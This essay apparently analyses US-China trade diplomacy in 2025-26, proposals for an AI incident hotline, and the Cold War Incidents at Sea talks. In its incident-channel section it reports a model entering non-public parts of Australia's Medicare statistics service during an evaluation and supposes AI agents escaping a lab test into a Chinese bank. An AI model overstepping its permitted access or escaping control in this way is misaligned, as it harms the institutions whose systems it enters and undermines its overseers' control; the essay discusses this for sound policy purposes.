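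In April 2024 the two governments promised to make full use of the exchange (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). It is unclear what happened to it after that. In October 2025 China's commerce ministry said it had warned Washington about new rare-earth controls through a "bilateral export control dialogue mechanism", which may have been the 2023 exchange or a successor. The US trade representative said nobody had notified his side.

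### Autumn 2025, step by step

The quarrel started because the two sides understood a promise differently. In May 2025 Bessent and He agreed in Geneva to a truce that suspended the steep tariffs of that April. Capistrano writes in *US-China Misperceptions in the Race for Strategic Autonomy* that Washington promised to stop raising tariffs unilaterally and Beijing promised not to impose unilateral controls on rare earths. The Chinese took this to rule out any new unilateral measures, while the Americans seem to have thought they had promised only not to raise tariffs. Three more rounds of talks, the last in Madrid in September, did not resolve the misunderstanding.

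On 29 September, the Commerce Department's affiliates rule extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. The list names foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods. Before the rule, a legally separate foreign subsidiary of a listed company escaped the restrictions unless officials listed it too. The department explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could evade the controls by creating new firms, and that officials had spent a great deal of effort adding those firms one at a time. The risk consultancy Kharon estimated that the rule could raise the number of affected entities from about 3,400 to tens of thousands, according to Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50% Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule”*.

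American officials presented the rule as closing a loophole. *As the trade war resumes* (Lipsky, 2025) notes that the rule doesn't mention China, but that Beijing thought it broke the spirit of the Geneva talks. Chinese negotiators had expected a pause in new restrictions, but Washington had already blacklisted 34 more Chinese firms that month. Transport Topics' *US Tightens Export Controls on Chinese Subsidiaries* reported that Beijing warned of countermeasures as soon as the rule appeared.

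On 9 October, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, announced controls on rare earths, battery materials and related technology, some of which applied outside China. Under the notice translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), foreign manufacturers would need China's approval to export certain goods, including parts for chips and AI devices, if they contained even traces of Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used similar rules to control foreign-made chips.

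MOFCOM said that it would license civilian exports and that it had studied the likely effect on supply chains and found it "very limited". It called the controls a normal step in improving its own system, but its spokesman also presented them as a response to the affiliates rule, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). Bessent rejected that explanation and said China had meant to act "all along" (Fox Business' *Trump admin slams China’s 'global power grab' on rare earths*). Both accounts could be partly right. Ten days is not long to draft six detailed notices, so Chinese officials probably had them ready, but they might not have issued them if Washington had not acted first.

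On 10 October, Trump threatened to cancel his meeting with Xi over China's rare earth curbs, according to Michigan Public's *Trump threatens 'massive' tariffs and cancelling meeting after China's rare earth curb* (2025). He then announced an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November and controls on exports of critical software. He called the Chinese curbs "a real surprise". Greer told Fox that the Americans had asked for a phone call as soon as they heard about the curbs and that the Chinese had "deferred", the South China Morning Post reported.

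On 14 October MOFCOM said it had told the United States in advance. The Pekingnology newsletter article *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"* raised the possibility that the official who received the message had failed to tell Greer. The message may also have been too vague to alarm anyone, or MOFCOM may not have sent one. Neither government has published any such message.

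Beijing may have expected a milder response. Lipsky suggests Beijing either misjudged Trump or was looking ahead to the Supreme Court, which was about to hear a challenge to his tariff powers. Capistrano thinks some Chinese officials assumed Trump wanted his summit too much to retaliate. When MOFCOM then stressed that most civilian buyers would get licenses, Trump probably took this to mean his threat had worked.

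Trump and Xi met after all in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. According to Kharon, the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its October controls for a year in return. The two sides published no joint text, although Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* found their separate accounts generally consistent. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, predicted in *The Trump-Xi Summit* that Beijing would conclude that "escalating to de-escalate" had worked, because it had forced a return to the understanding reached in Madrid six weeks earlier. If so, Chinese officials learned that cutting off magnet exports gets faster results than explaining a grievance in a dialogue.

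### Would earlier notice have helped?

A dispute over port fees was running at the same time, and it offers a useful comparison because nobody could call it a surprise.

| Measure | Notice beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US port fees on Chinese ships | Public from 17 April, due to start on 14 October | Months of consultation, then Chinese fees on American ships |
| US affiliates rule | Bessent "apparently" told He, according to Capistrano; took effect at once | Chinese rare-earth controls ten days later |
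| Chinese rare-earth controls | China says it gave notice; Greer denies it | American tariff threat the next day |
| US tariff of 100 percent | Three weeks between announcement and start date | Working-level talks on 13 October, then the truce |

The port fees show that advance notice does not resolve conflicting interests. China had six months to respond. It sent a written reply and proposed ways for the two shipping industries to cooperate, but Washington imposed the fees anyway and China retaliated.

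The port fees also led to what may have been the clearest warning of the episode. Li Chenggang, a Chinese vice minister of commerce, visited Washington in late August, and Bessent later said Li had threatened that China would "cause global chaos" over the fees. In The Independent's *Scott Bessent says Chinese top trade envoy came to Washington uninvited*, Bessent calls Li "unhinged" and wonders whether he had "gone rogue". China's commerce ministry said this seriously distorted the facts, according to Pekingnology's *MOFCOM's Q&A today on Bessent, Greer, APEC talks, Nexperia, etc* (2025). If Bessent quoted Li correctly, a Chinese official warned him of a disruptive response six weeks before one came, and Bessent did not believe him. He had some reason for doubt, since negotiators often exaggerate their threats.

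A longer public warning about the affiliates rule would have given listed companies time to sell their stakes down to 49 percent. A private warning to He would have avoided most of that problem, but if Bessent gave one, it made no visible difference.

Better notice of the rare-earth controls might have helped a little more. Greer would have had his phone call before Trump posted, and Chinese officials could have explained which buyers would get licenses. MOFCOM said on 16 October that its notice was meant to minimize misjudgments of this kind. But Trump would still have objected to rules that let Beijing decide which foreign factories could use its metals.

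A written list of what the Geneva truce covered would probably have helped more than advance notice of any single step. Either Washington would have known that Beijing counted blacklists as a breach, or Beijing would have known that Washington intended to keep adding to them. It also helped that Trump's tariff and most of the Chinese controls, unlike the affiliates rule, were not due to start for several weeks, so the two presidents could drop them at Busan before they had done their full damage.

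### Boards for the easy goods

The new boards for trade and investment, which the two governments agreed on in May 2026, were supposed to make this kind of dispute easier to manage. The trade board began with the easy task of choosing goods for the $30 billion tariff cut. Greer said in September that the aim was to identify "non-sensitive" products, such as consumer goods from China and farm products or medical devices from the United States. Law360's *US, China Reach Deal On Tariff Cuts On $30B In Goods Each* reported that month that the two sides had agreed on a list.

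Chips and rare earths are among the most sensitive goods, so they stayed with Bessent, Greer and He. In June, *How drones, tariffs and rare earths could test US-China detente* (Root, 2026) warned that the boards had been left vague on key issues and that someone could exploit this.

Washington also controls chip sales to China through export licenses. In May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip though not the company's best, to about ten Chinese companies, each of which could buy up to 75,000. Under rules from January, the US government would take a share of the revenue and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that this made Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. By late May,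 Nvidia had not delivered any of these chips.

The Fudan researchers also call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. They don't propose a "chips for safety" bargain. But if Chinese officials think the same way, a refused export license could damage the AI talks even if nobody in them had mentioned chips.

Bessent and Greer held a video call with He on 30 July to prepare for Xi's visit. Bessent told Axios that he expected Beijing to fully meet its commitments on rare earths and farm goods. A source familiar with the talks complained that China had adopted measures that created risks for American firms and sought "to deter lawful U.S. national security actions". Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* does not identify the measures, but quotes the source's warning that further escalation "will have consequences".

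He had complaints too. Two days earlier, the Trump administration had announced a ban on imports of Chinese power inverters and robots, including robot vacuum cleaners. Chen writes in *Strategic Stability, Different Scripts* that Beijing took the "strategic stability" promised in May to mean no more American measures, whereas Washington took it to mean managing tensions while cooperation continued. This repeated the Geneva misunderstanding of a year earlier.

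### When the product is a model

The trade dispute has also spread to AI models themselves. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can be a cheap way to copy a model's abilities. In a memorandum before the May summit, the White House science office accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. The office called for government agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence on the practice and coordinate their defenses.

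In July, the Chinese startup Moonshot published the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of Kimi K3, the model that prompted Bessent's talk of sanctions. Bessent also accused Chinese technology firms of stealing intellectual property, and some members of Congress wanted to ban all Chinese AI models. According to Chen, American delegates at a regional meeting in Chengdu raised their complaints privately and avoided harsh words in public.

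Distillation is fairly easy to classify as a trade dispute because it concerns who may profit from whose work. Open-weight models are harder to classify because they can be misused and also draw customers away from American companies when a free Chinese model is nearly as good as theirs. An American official who wants Moonshot to add safeguards may be concerned only about criminals, but a ban would also benefit American companies. Chinese officials therefore have difficulty telling safety concerns from commercial motives.

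### A truce with two expiry dates

The Busan truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but on 23 September Bessent announced that it would continue until 10 January 2027. He said he had met He Lifeng to see whether they could do "a bigger deal", according to the ChinaTechNews report *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent was satisfied with China's soybean purchases but not with its purchases of other farm goods. China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) said the extension gave businesses important but short-lived clarity.

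Both governments carried out the extension in early November, after another video call. Washington kept the affiliates rule suspended. Beijing continued to suspend tariffs, port fees and measures against 27 American companies and other entities (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). On 24 November China separately extended until 27 January its suspension of a near-ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three other metals with military uses (People's Daily, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

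As of early December, both governments have suspended the measures that caused the crisis of 2025 but have not withdrawn them, and either could bring them back within weeks.

### The same officials for trade and AI

The newly promoted Li Chenggang also took part in the September talks on trade and AI in New York, less than a year after Bessent called him unhinged (eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026)). The same officials handle both subjects partly by accident of staffing. The Fudan researchers note that David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House, moved to an advisory role in March, and that the trade teams were already discussing AI before the May summit.

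The best reason to keep the channel between Bessent and He is that they can take a message directly to the presidents. The 2023 exchange was narrow, staffed by people who knew the subject, and closed to bargaining, much as many experts want the AI dialogue to be. But if MOFCOM's account of October 2025 is true, a warning sent through a channel of that kind never reached the US trade representative, let alone Trump.

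Trade negotiators are less well placed to make a warning believable. When Li delivered his warning about port fees in Washington, Bessent took it as a bargaining threat. In the cheap-talk model, listeners learn less as the speaker's bias grows, and a trade negotiator has a large bias. Suppose Bessent tells He Lifeng that a Chinese open-weight model is unusually good at helping hackers. He Lifeng would want to know this if it were true, but he would also remember the threatened sanctions and wonder which American company had complained.

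There is no public evidence that either government has made the AI talks conditional on trade terms. July's quarrels did not stop the September session, but both presidents wanted a successful summit that week, so it was a weak test of whether the talks can survive such disputes. The AI talks can also become tied to trade without either side demanding it. The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reported that the two governments announced the tariff cuts, the longer truce and the AI dialogue together. If Bessent now tries to assemble his bigger deal, both Bessent and He will be tempted to hold back AI cooperation to offer at the end.

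A more immediate problem is that Bessent and He have to settle the future of the truce by 10 January, just when they also need to appoint specialists and approve topics for the AI dialogue. If the truce talks go badly, there may be no trade round to attach an AI session to.

Moving AI entirely to other officials would solve this but would lose the access that Bessent and He provide. The technical working group that Xiao and Kimmel recommend could keep that access by reporting to the two men, if it could meet without waiting for a round of trade talks. It could also adopt a rule from 2023 that specialists explain but do not negotiate. It would need meeting dates that neither man could postpone because of a trade dispute, such as a shortfall in farm purchases.

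## The AI incident channel and the body behind it

The incident channel exists so that an official who learns that an American model is loose inside a Chinese bank can reach someone in Beijing the same day, rather than waiting for the next working group meeting. Bessent proposed it to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next day that chip export controls were not part of it and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. Both governments announced the channel within a week.

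### What the two governments have settled

Each government described the channel in one sentence of its summit account. Bessent added a little in his November speech, saying that either nation should be able to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Read literally, this means that Washington warns Beijing about American models and Beijing warns Washington about Chinese ones. It is less clear who would send a warning if criminals ran a Chinese open model from a server in a third country, since Beijing might not know about it.

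The two governments have not publicly named the channel's staff or defined an incident, and EconoTimes found no public statement of what either side should do after an alert. They have not announced a deadline beyond Bessent's "promptly". The EconoTimes article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. Officials may have agreed on some of these details in private, but no such text is publicly known as of 5 December.

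### One alert from start to finish

Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American laboratory and get into the network of a Chinese state bank.

The laboratory first has to notice that its model has entered the bank's systems. A similar intrusion occurred in June 2026, when, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, though OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the bank's engineers notice before the laboratory does, they will see an unexplained intrusion from American servers, and Beijing may decide what happened before Washington knows about it.

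The laboratory then has to tell its own government. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes incident reporting as underdeveloped in both countries. Its recommendations, published after the May summit, are provisional. An American laboratory would probably call the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. But its lawyers may want to finish an internal investigation first, leaving Chinese investigators without the facts in the meantime. In China the natural recipient is the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), which oversees security assessments of models before release. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so Beijing expects them, but Chinese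 companies may still not report them quickly.

Next, someone has to decide to tell a rival about an American failure. CAISI would understand the incident but could hardly make that decision alone. Bessent has the relationship with He, but his department does not test models. Intelligence officials may object that a notice would reveal what American agents can do to a bank. Officials will also want to know the cause before sending anything, although finding it could take weeks. They could avoid much of this delay by agreeing in advance that a first notice only has to include what they know so far.

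Elmgren and Koh want each message to stick to technical facts and follow a standard template, which the two sides could adapt from existing work such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. In the bank example, the Chinese would need to know when the agents got in, which internet addresses they are using, whether they are still running and how to shut them out. A notice about "an anomaly involving a model" would be too vague to help, but a step-by-step account of how the agents beat the bank's defenses could show other intruders how to do the same.

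The Chinese duty officer must also be sure that the message is real. A third party that had broken into the bank would gain a great deal by forging an American notice that called the break-in an accident, and AI has made voices easy to fake. The two governments could exchange codes in advance and confirm each notice through an embassy. Both precautions take time, so an officer could still be checking a genuine warning during the hours when it would be most useful. The line must also run on equipment that the incident could not disable.

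Then Beijing has to respond, and to be useful it must at least acknowledge the message. Otherwise, officials in Washington can't tell whether their counterparts have read it, are still deciding what to say or have chosen to ignore it. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, favor a text-only line on which a junior official could acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. They credit the idea to Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global catastrophic risks.

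Some weeks later, engineers from both countries should compare records. If the bank's logs do not match the American notice, Beijing will know to discount the next one. Such reviews can easily fail, because the laboratory may refuse to hand over logs that a court could use against it, and diplomats may use the meeting to complain. But without a review, a government that sends a false notice is unlikely to face consequences.

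A notice arrives only if detection, reporting, the decision to send it and delivery all succeed. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, about 81 percent of accidents will produce a notice that arrives, and if each succeeds 80 percent of the time, the share falls to about 41 percent.

### From a hotline to a standing body

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), written three weeks after the Geneva talks, takes its model from the Cold War. Before 1963, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph messenger for urgent cables, and the ambassador later recalled praying that he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments installed a direct line. Their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents relied on that line for warnings and also covered notice of planned missile launches.

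Ruhl wanted an equivalent agreement for AI, using either a new line or the existing ones, and covering both civilian and military systems. He described two situations where it might help. In one, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that a model in a third country has begun gathering money on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure, and the two governments have minutes to act.

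He also suggested that the two sides notify each other of major training runs and new military AI systems. At the time, Biden's executive order required American companies to tell their own government about large training runs, but the order has since been rescinded, which weakens the suggestion. Notice of a training run would also give a rival information about who is ahead, the kind of subject on which statements that can't be verified are least informative.

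Elmgren and Koh propose something narrower. They argue that a dedicated line would fix four weaknesses in the existing ones:

- **Speed.** The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.
- **Expertise.** The people on these lines may be unable to judge what a model's behavior means.
- **Protocols.** Neither government has shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents to fall back on.
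- **Resilience.** China has let the lines go quiet during political disputes.

Their line would be voluntary and carry only information. It would cover misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control and stolen models, while attacks that clearly come from a state would go to other channels. They suggest that the State Department, which already runs the center that exchanges nuclear notifications, lead the American side with support from CAISI. The foreign ministry and the CAC could host the line in China. Bessent and He, who now lead the dialogue, could still leave staffing the line to these agencies.

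They also expected Americans to worry that China would demand concessions in return for joining. They thought the best protection was for both governments to fear the same incidents, so that neither would withhold the channel to gain leverage. They saw signs of this shared fear in Washington's reaction to Mythos and in Xi's references to "technological loss of control". It is encouraging that Beijing accepted the channel within days in September, without any public concession on chips. But Xi was about to visit Washington, and both governments wanted something to announce.

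In September 2026 Elmgren and a co-author enlarged the idea into a permanent body. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, call it AIRID and give it four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
3. setting procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
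4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

Representatives appointed by each government would lead a coordinating group. Below it, subgroups on military and non-military matters would include technical officials, people from industry and cybersecurity specialists. The two governments would set up this structure in phases. Its format comes from the MMCA maritime safety talks. Officials would adapt existing defense channels, including the Defense Telephone Link, to handle military AI accidents in the physical world.

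| Design | The line | What it covers | Who would run it | What it adds to alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl | New or existing hotline | Civilian and military AI | Not specified in detail; meant to reach the highest levels quickly | Notice of major training runs and new military systems |
| Elmgren and Koh | New dedicated line | Malfunctions, misuse, theft and loss of control | State Department with CAISI; foreign ministry with the CAC, as one option | Routine exchange of technical information |
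| Godek and Elmgren | Procedures agreed within a standing body | Civilian and military AI, with defense lines for physical accidents | Coordinating group and subgroups | Shared definitions, regular exchange, review |

The body's large advantage over a bare hotline is that the person who receives a notice may have met the sender and will have helped write the definitions in the message. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the general case in the rest of its title, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". But a larger body also has more meetings that a government could cancel in anger, so it would be sensible to put the hotline in a separate agreement. Officials could then keep answering it while the coordinating group was not meeting.

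### The call in February 2023

All three designs depend on someone answering. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had entered US airspace, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the Defense Telephone Link, but Wei refused. China's defense ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for an exchange.

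The two militaries had agreed on the link in 2008, after years of negotiation, and added video in 2015. American officials believed it was meant for incidents like this one. Freeman and McFarland, who study Chinese foreign policy, conclude that Beijing values negotiating such lines as a way to repair relations but rarely uses them in a crisis.

The link did work in the fall of 2020. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to start a crisis before the election. Unofficial contacts had told the Pentagon that the Chinese were worried. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Beijing welcomed the 2020 call because it thought an American attack might be imminent, whereas in 2023 it did not see a similar crisis. The explanation is plausible, but two calls are too few to establish a rule.

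They give several reasons for China's distrust of hotlines. The one in their title is that Chinese leaders see crisis lines as seatbelts for speeders. A reliable way to limit the consequences of an incident makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to keep operating close to China, and Beijing wants them to leave. Chinese military writers also describe crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick, reassuring call could waste those opportunities.

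Others concern power and secrecy. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and so can't risk being as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts building and concealing its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. Many Chinese officials also regard hotlines as a distraction from what they see as the root cause of instability, Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and core interests.

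The last reason is organizational. Junior Chinese officials have little authority, and they risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government. Nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a position, and that can take days. This alone could explain why Austin's call went unanswered.

Parts of this carry over to AI better than others. A Chinese official could fairly object that a channel for reporting runaway agents lets American laboratories keep running dangerous tests and apologize afterwards. The best answer would be a review in which the reporting side has to explain what it has changed since the accident. Secrecy would matter most for military systems, since neither side is likely to volunteer much about them.

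On the other hand, a notice about agents inside a Chinese bank could help the bank remove them, while Wei could expect only an awkward conversation from Austin's call. If Beijing answers when it feels threatened, it would have a reason to read the notice, and it could use the contents without replying.

The reverse case, in which a Chinese laboratory's agents were loose in an American power company, looks harder because Chinese officials would have to start the conversation and admit a failure. In the crises that Freeman and McFarland describe, the Americans were nearly always the ones trying to get through, so those crises offer little evidence of whether Beijing would place the call. With a text line, an official would not have to improvise in front of a foreigner, but he would probably still need permission to send the first message.

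Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to host the channel because they expect military ones to be more sensitive to politics. History only partly supports this. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, China's foreign ministry, a civilian agency, kept the American ambassador waiting for twelve hours. The two countries have also had a hotline on cybercrime and related issues since 2016, which might be a better starting point than the defense link if officials still use it.

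The military channel is active again for now. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) carried a defense ministry statement that the two militaries' working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. It was the group's fourth meeting. The two sides set up what appears to be the same group in 2020, so it has met less than once a year on average.

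### What a notice is worth and what silence costs

A working channel changes how officials interpret an incident even when no message comes. Suppose an American official discovers agents from a Chinese laboratory in a power company's network. Before hearing anything from Beijing, she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. She also thinks Beijing would notify Washington of 80 percent of accidents and falsely report 30 percent of attacks as accidents. These numbers are illustrative.

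Out of 100 such incidents, 80 would be accidents and 20 would be attacks. Beijing would send notices for 64 of the accidents and 6 of the attacks. The chance that an incident was deliberate, given a notice, is therefore

6 / (64 + 6) = 8.6%, or about 9%.

In the other 30 cases nothing arrives. Sixteen of these are accidents and 14 are attacks, so the chance after silence is

14 / (16 + 14) = 46.7%, or about 47%.

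Her suspicion falls by more than half when she receives a notice and more than doubles when she doesn't. Her average suspicion across all 100 incidents is still 20 percent, because 20 of them are attacks, so the channel only helps her judge which incidents are more worrying. Six of the 70 notices are lies, so the power company should keep defending itself even after receiving a notice.

The next table shows what happens as the channel becomes more reliable at reporting accidents, while the rate of false notices stays at 30 percent.

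| Accidents notified | Chance of an attack after a notice | Chance of an attack after silence | Accidents with no notice, per 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 56 |
| 50% | 13% | 26% | 40 |
| 80% | 9% | 47% | 16 |
| 95% | 7% | 78% | 4 |

In the top row, Beijing sends notices equally often for accidents and attacks, so a notice does not help distinguish between them. In each lower row, Beijing reports a larger share of its accidents, so silence is stronger evidence of an attack. Raising that share from 80 to 95 percent makes a notice only slightly more informative, but it raises the estimated probability of an attack after silence from 47 to 78 percent.

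Whether this is dangerous depends on how officials act on their suspicions. Suppose Washington would retaliate whenever it thought an attack more likely than not. Without a channel, it would never retaliate in this example, because the chance of an attack stays at 20 percent. It would still hold back if the channel were 80 percent reliable. At 95 percent, it would retaliate in all 18 silent cases. Fourteen of those would be real attacks that it would otherwise have let pass, so a reliable channel is not simply worse. The other four would be accidents, and Washington would punish China for them because it had come to depend on the channel.

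Overconfidence in the other country's reporting does similar harm. Suppose each of the four steps in the chain works only 80 percent of the time in China, so that Beijing reports 41 percent of accidents to Washington. Silence should then raise the chance of an attack only slightly, to 23 percent. An American who still assumes that Beijing reports 80 percent will estimate it at 47 percent, entirely because of that mistaken assumption. Officials therefore have good reason to use their regular meetings to explain what their companies have to report at home, and how quickly.

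The example shows why both governments need the same written threshold, with sample cases, for which incidents require a notice. Silence is evidence only about incidents that the other side was supposed to report. If the threshold is vague, an American may count an incident as reportable when his Chinese counterpart honestly thought it too small, and he will mistake an ordinary difference of judgment for a sign of guilt. At first, the threshold should cover a small class of incidents that each government is confident its companies would detect and report.

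Severity alone would be a poor way to choose that class. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. That would include a collapsing power grid, but apparently not a model that got into Australia's Medicare statistics and harmed nobody. If the statistics had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect espionage. The threshold should therefore also cover any case in which one country's model enters the other's government or critical systems without permission, even if it does no damage. Such cases are easy to describe, and they are where a notice would do most to prevent a misreading.

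Elmgren and Koh do not want the channel to deal with attribution, the question of who was responsible. That is a sensible rule for what officials write, but the recipient will draw a conclusion about responsibility from any notice or the lack of one.

A deadline for first notices would also help. If the two sides agreed that each government would send one within, say, 24 hours of learning of an incident, officials would know not to read anything into the first few hours of silence. They should also be able to use the line to ask about an intrusion they have found, and "we did not know about this and are looking into it" should be an acceptable answer. A government that did not know has not broken the rule, because the 24 hours start only when it learns of the incident.

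Smaller incidents and near misses could go into a monthly exchange, which would keep the line in use without urgent calls and give each side a record of how often the other's notices arrive and prove accurate. Until American officials have such a record for China, they have little basis for assuming 80 percent and should treat Chinese silence after an incident as very weak evidence of an attack.

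## Whether talks survive when relations break down

American officials would need years to build such a record of Chinese notices, and relations will probably go through at least one serious crisis in that time. Supporters of issue-management dialogue expect the talks to outlast it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some dangers threaten both countries, however badly they are getting on.
2. Technical talks about those dangers cost a government little politically.
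3. Governments tend to keep a contact that is useful and costs little.
4. Technical talks can therefore continue when summits and broader diplomacy stop.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued before the May summit that cooperation on AI, climate and pandemics needs neither shared values nor a general return to engagement, because no country can manage such risks alone. He made the argument in an essay for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026).

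The American and Soviet navies kept talking when relations broke down, which is enough to show that talks can continue. It is harder to say whether Washington and Beijing should expect the same of their own talks, and their record since 1999 is mostly discouraging.

### Collisions and a crashed bomber

In 1967 American and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The collisions did little more than dent hulls, but Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, said future orders to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet navy's commander, replied that it was not hard to imagine what would happen if colliding warships began shooting at each other. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, thinks the collisions were probably accidents and notes that many captains in the fast-growing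 Soviet fleet were inexperienced.

The next year a Soviet bomber flew low past the American aircraft carrier *Essex* off Norway, turned, and crashed into the sea. The ship's captain had to look for survivors and make sure Moscow did not think he had shot the plane down. His crew recovered human remains, and an officer, Edward Day, took them to a Soviet destroyer while both sides paid military honors, as the naval historian Winkler recounts in *Towards Multilateral Arrangements Regarding Incidents at Sea in Europe* (2021).

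Washington proposed talks on safety at sea, but Moscow refused until late 1970, after a Soviet exercise with more than 200 vessels had led to new dangerous encounters. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three main reasons for the agreement that followed: both governments feared that a small incident could turn into a war, Soviet ships and planes had begun to spy on Americans much as Americans spied on them, and relations were generally improving. Redden and Saunders think the fear of escalation probably mattered most.

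When the delegations met in Moscow, Day led the American side of the group on aircraft. His counterpart, General Nikolay Vishensky, wanted planes to stay at least 1,500 meters from the other side's warships, which would have hampered American reconnaissance. With the talks stuck, Day told the story of the airman whose body he had returned in 1968. Vishensky became emotional and told him the airman was his son. According to Winkler, the two men made progress after that.

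The US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. Crews may not aim weapons or searchlights at the other side's ships, and pilots may not simulate attacks on them. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and sends complaints through its naval attaché, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Officers meet every year to review what has happened. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the two sides still disagreed 45 years later about how close they could come to each other.

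### The reviews after Afghanistan

Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the Americans at the first review in 1973, told his team to listen as much as they talked and to take no interest in Soviet secrets. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that the meeting extended the agreement to merchant ships.

Relations worsened after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. US-Soviet trade talks stopped until January 1985, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. The naval review due in Moscow on 12 May 1980 nearly did not go ahead either. That April, the American ship *Harlan County* was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the US Navy complained of six violations in eight days, followed by two more. The head of the US Navy thought about postponing the review, and Pentagon officials considered moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna.

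M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, talked the Americans out of postponing the IncSea review. He argued that if they postponed, Moscow could say they had breached the agreement and that it would have to be renegotiated. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with this kind of complaint. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the delegation went to Moscow on time but refused the lavish social program. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

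According to an April 1981 memo in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Navy* folder, the State Department had reconciled holding the meeting with its anger over Afghanistan by cutting the review from ten days to five and dropping the usual goodwill tour. The department planned to do the same again. Another memo in the folder quotes Dennis Blair, who had attended one of the sessions. He thought the Soviets valued the talks more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club".

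In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement. Its Pacific commander, Admiral Sylvester Foley, later said that the Soviets had stopped when told to.

A quarrel over hospitality finally disrupted the schedule. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger protested by removing the social events from that year's review. According to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, he did this over the Navy's objections and without consulting the secretary of state. The Soviets then canceled. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea* reported that this was the first review the two navies had failed to hold on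 schedule, but that both governments still called the talks important and agreed to look for another date. Weinberger probably saw the dinners as a courtesy he could withdraw without affecting the work, but if Blair was right about the membership badge, they were part of what the Soviet officers came for.

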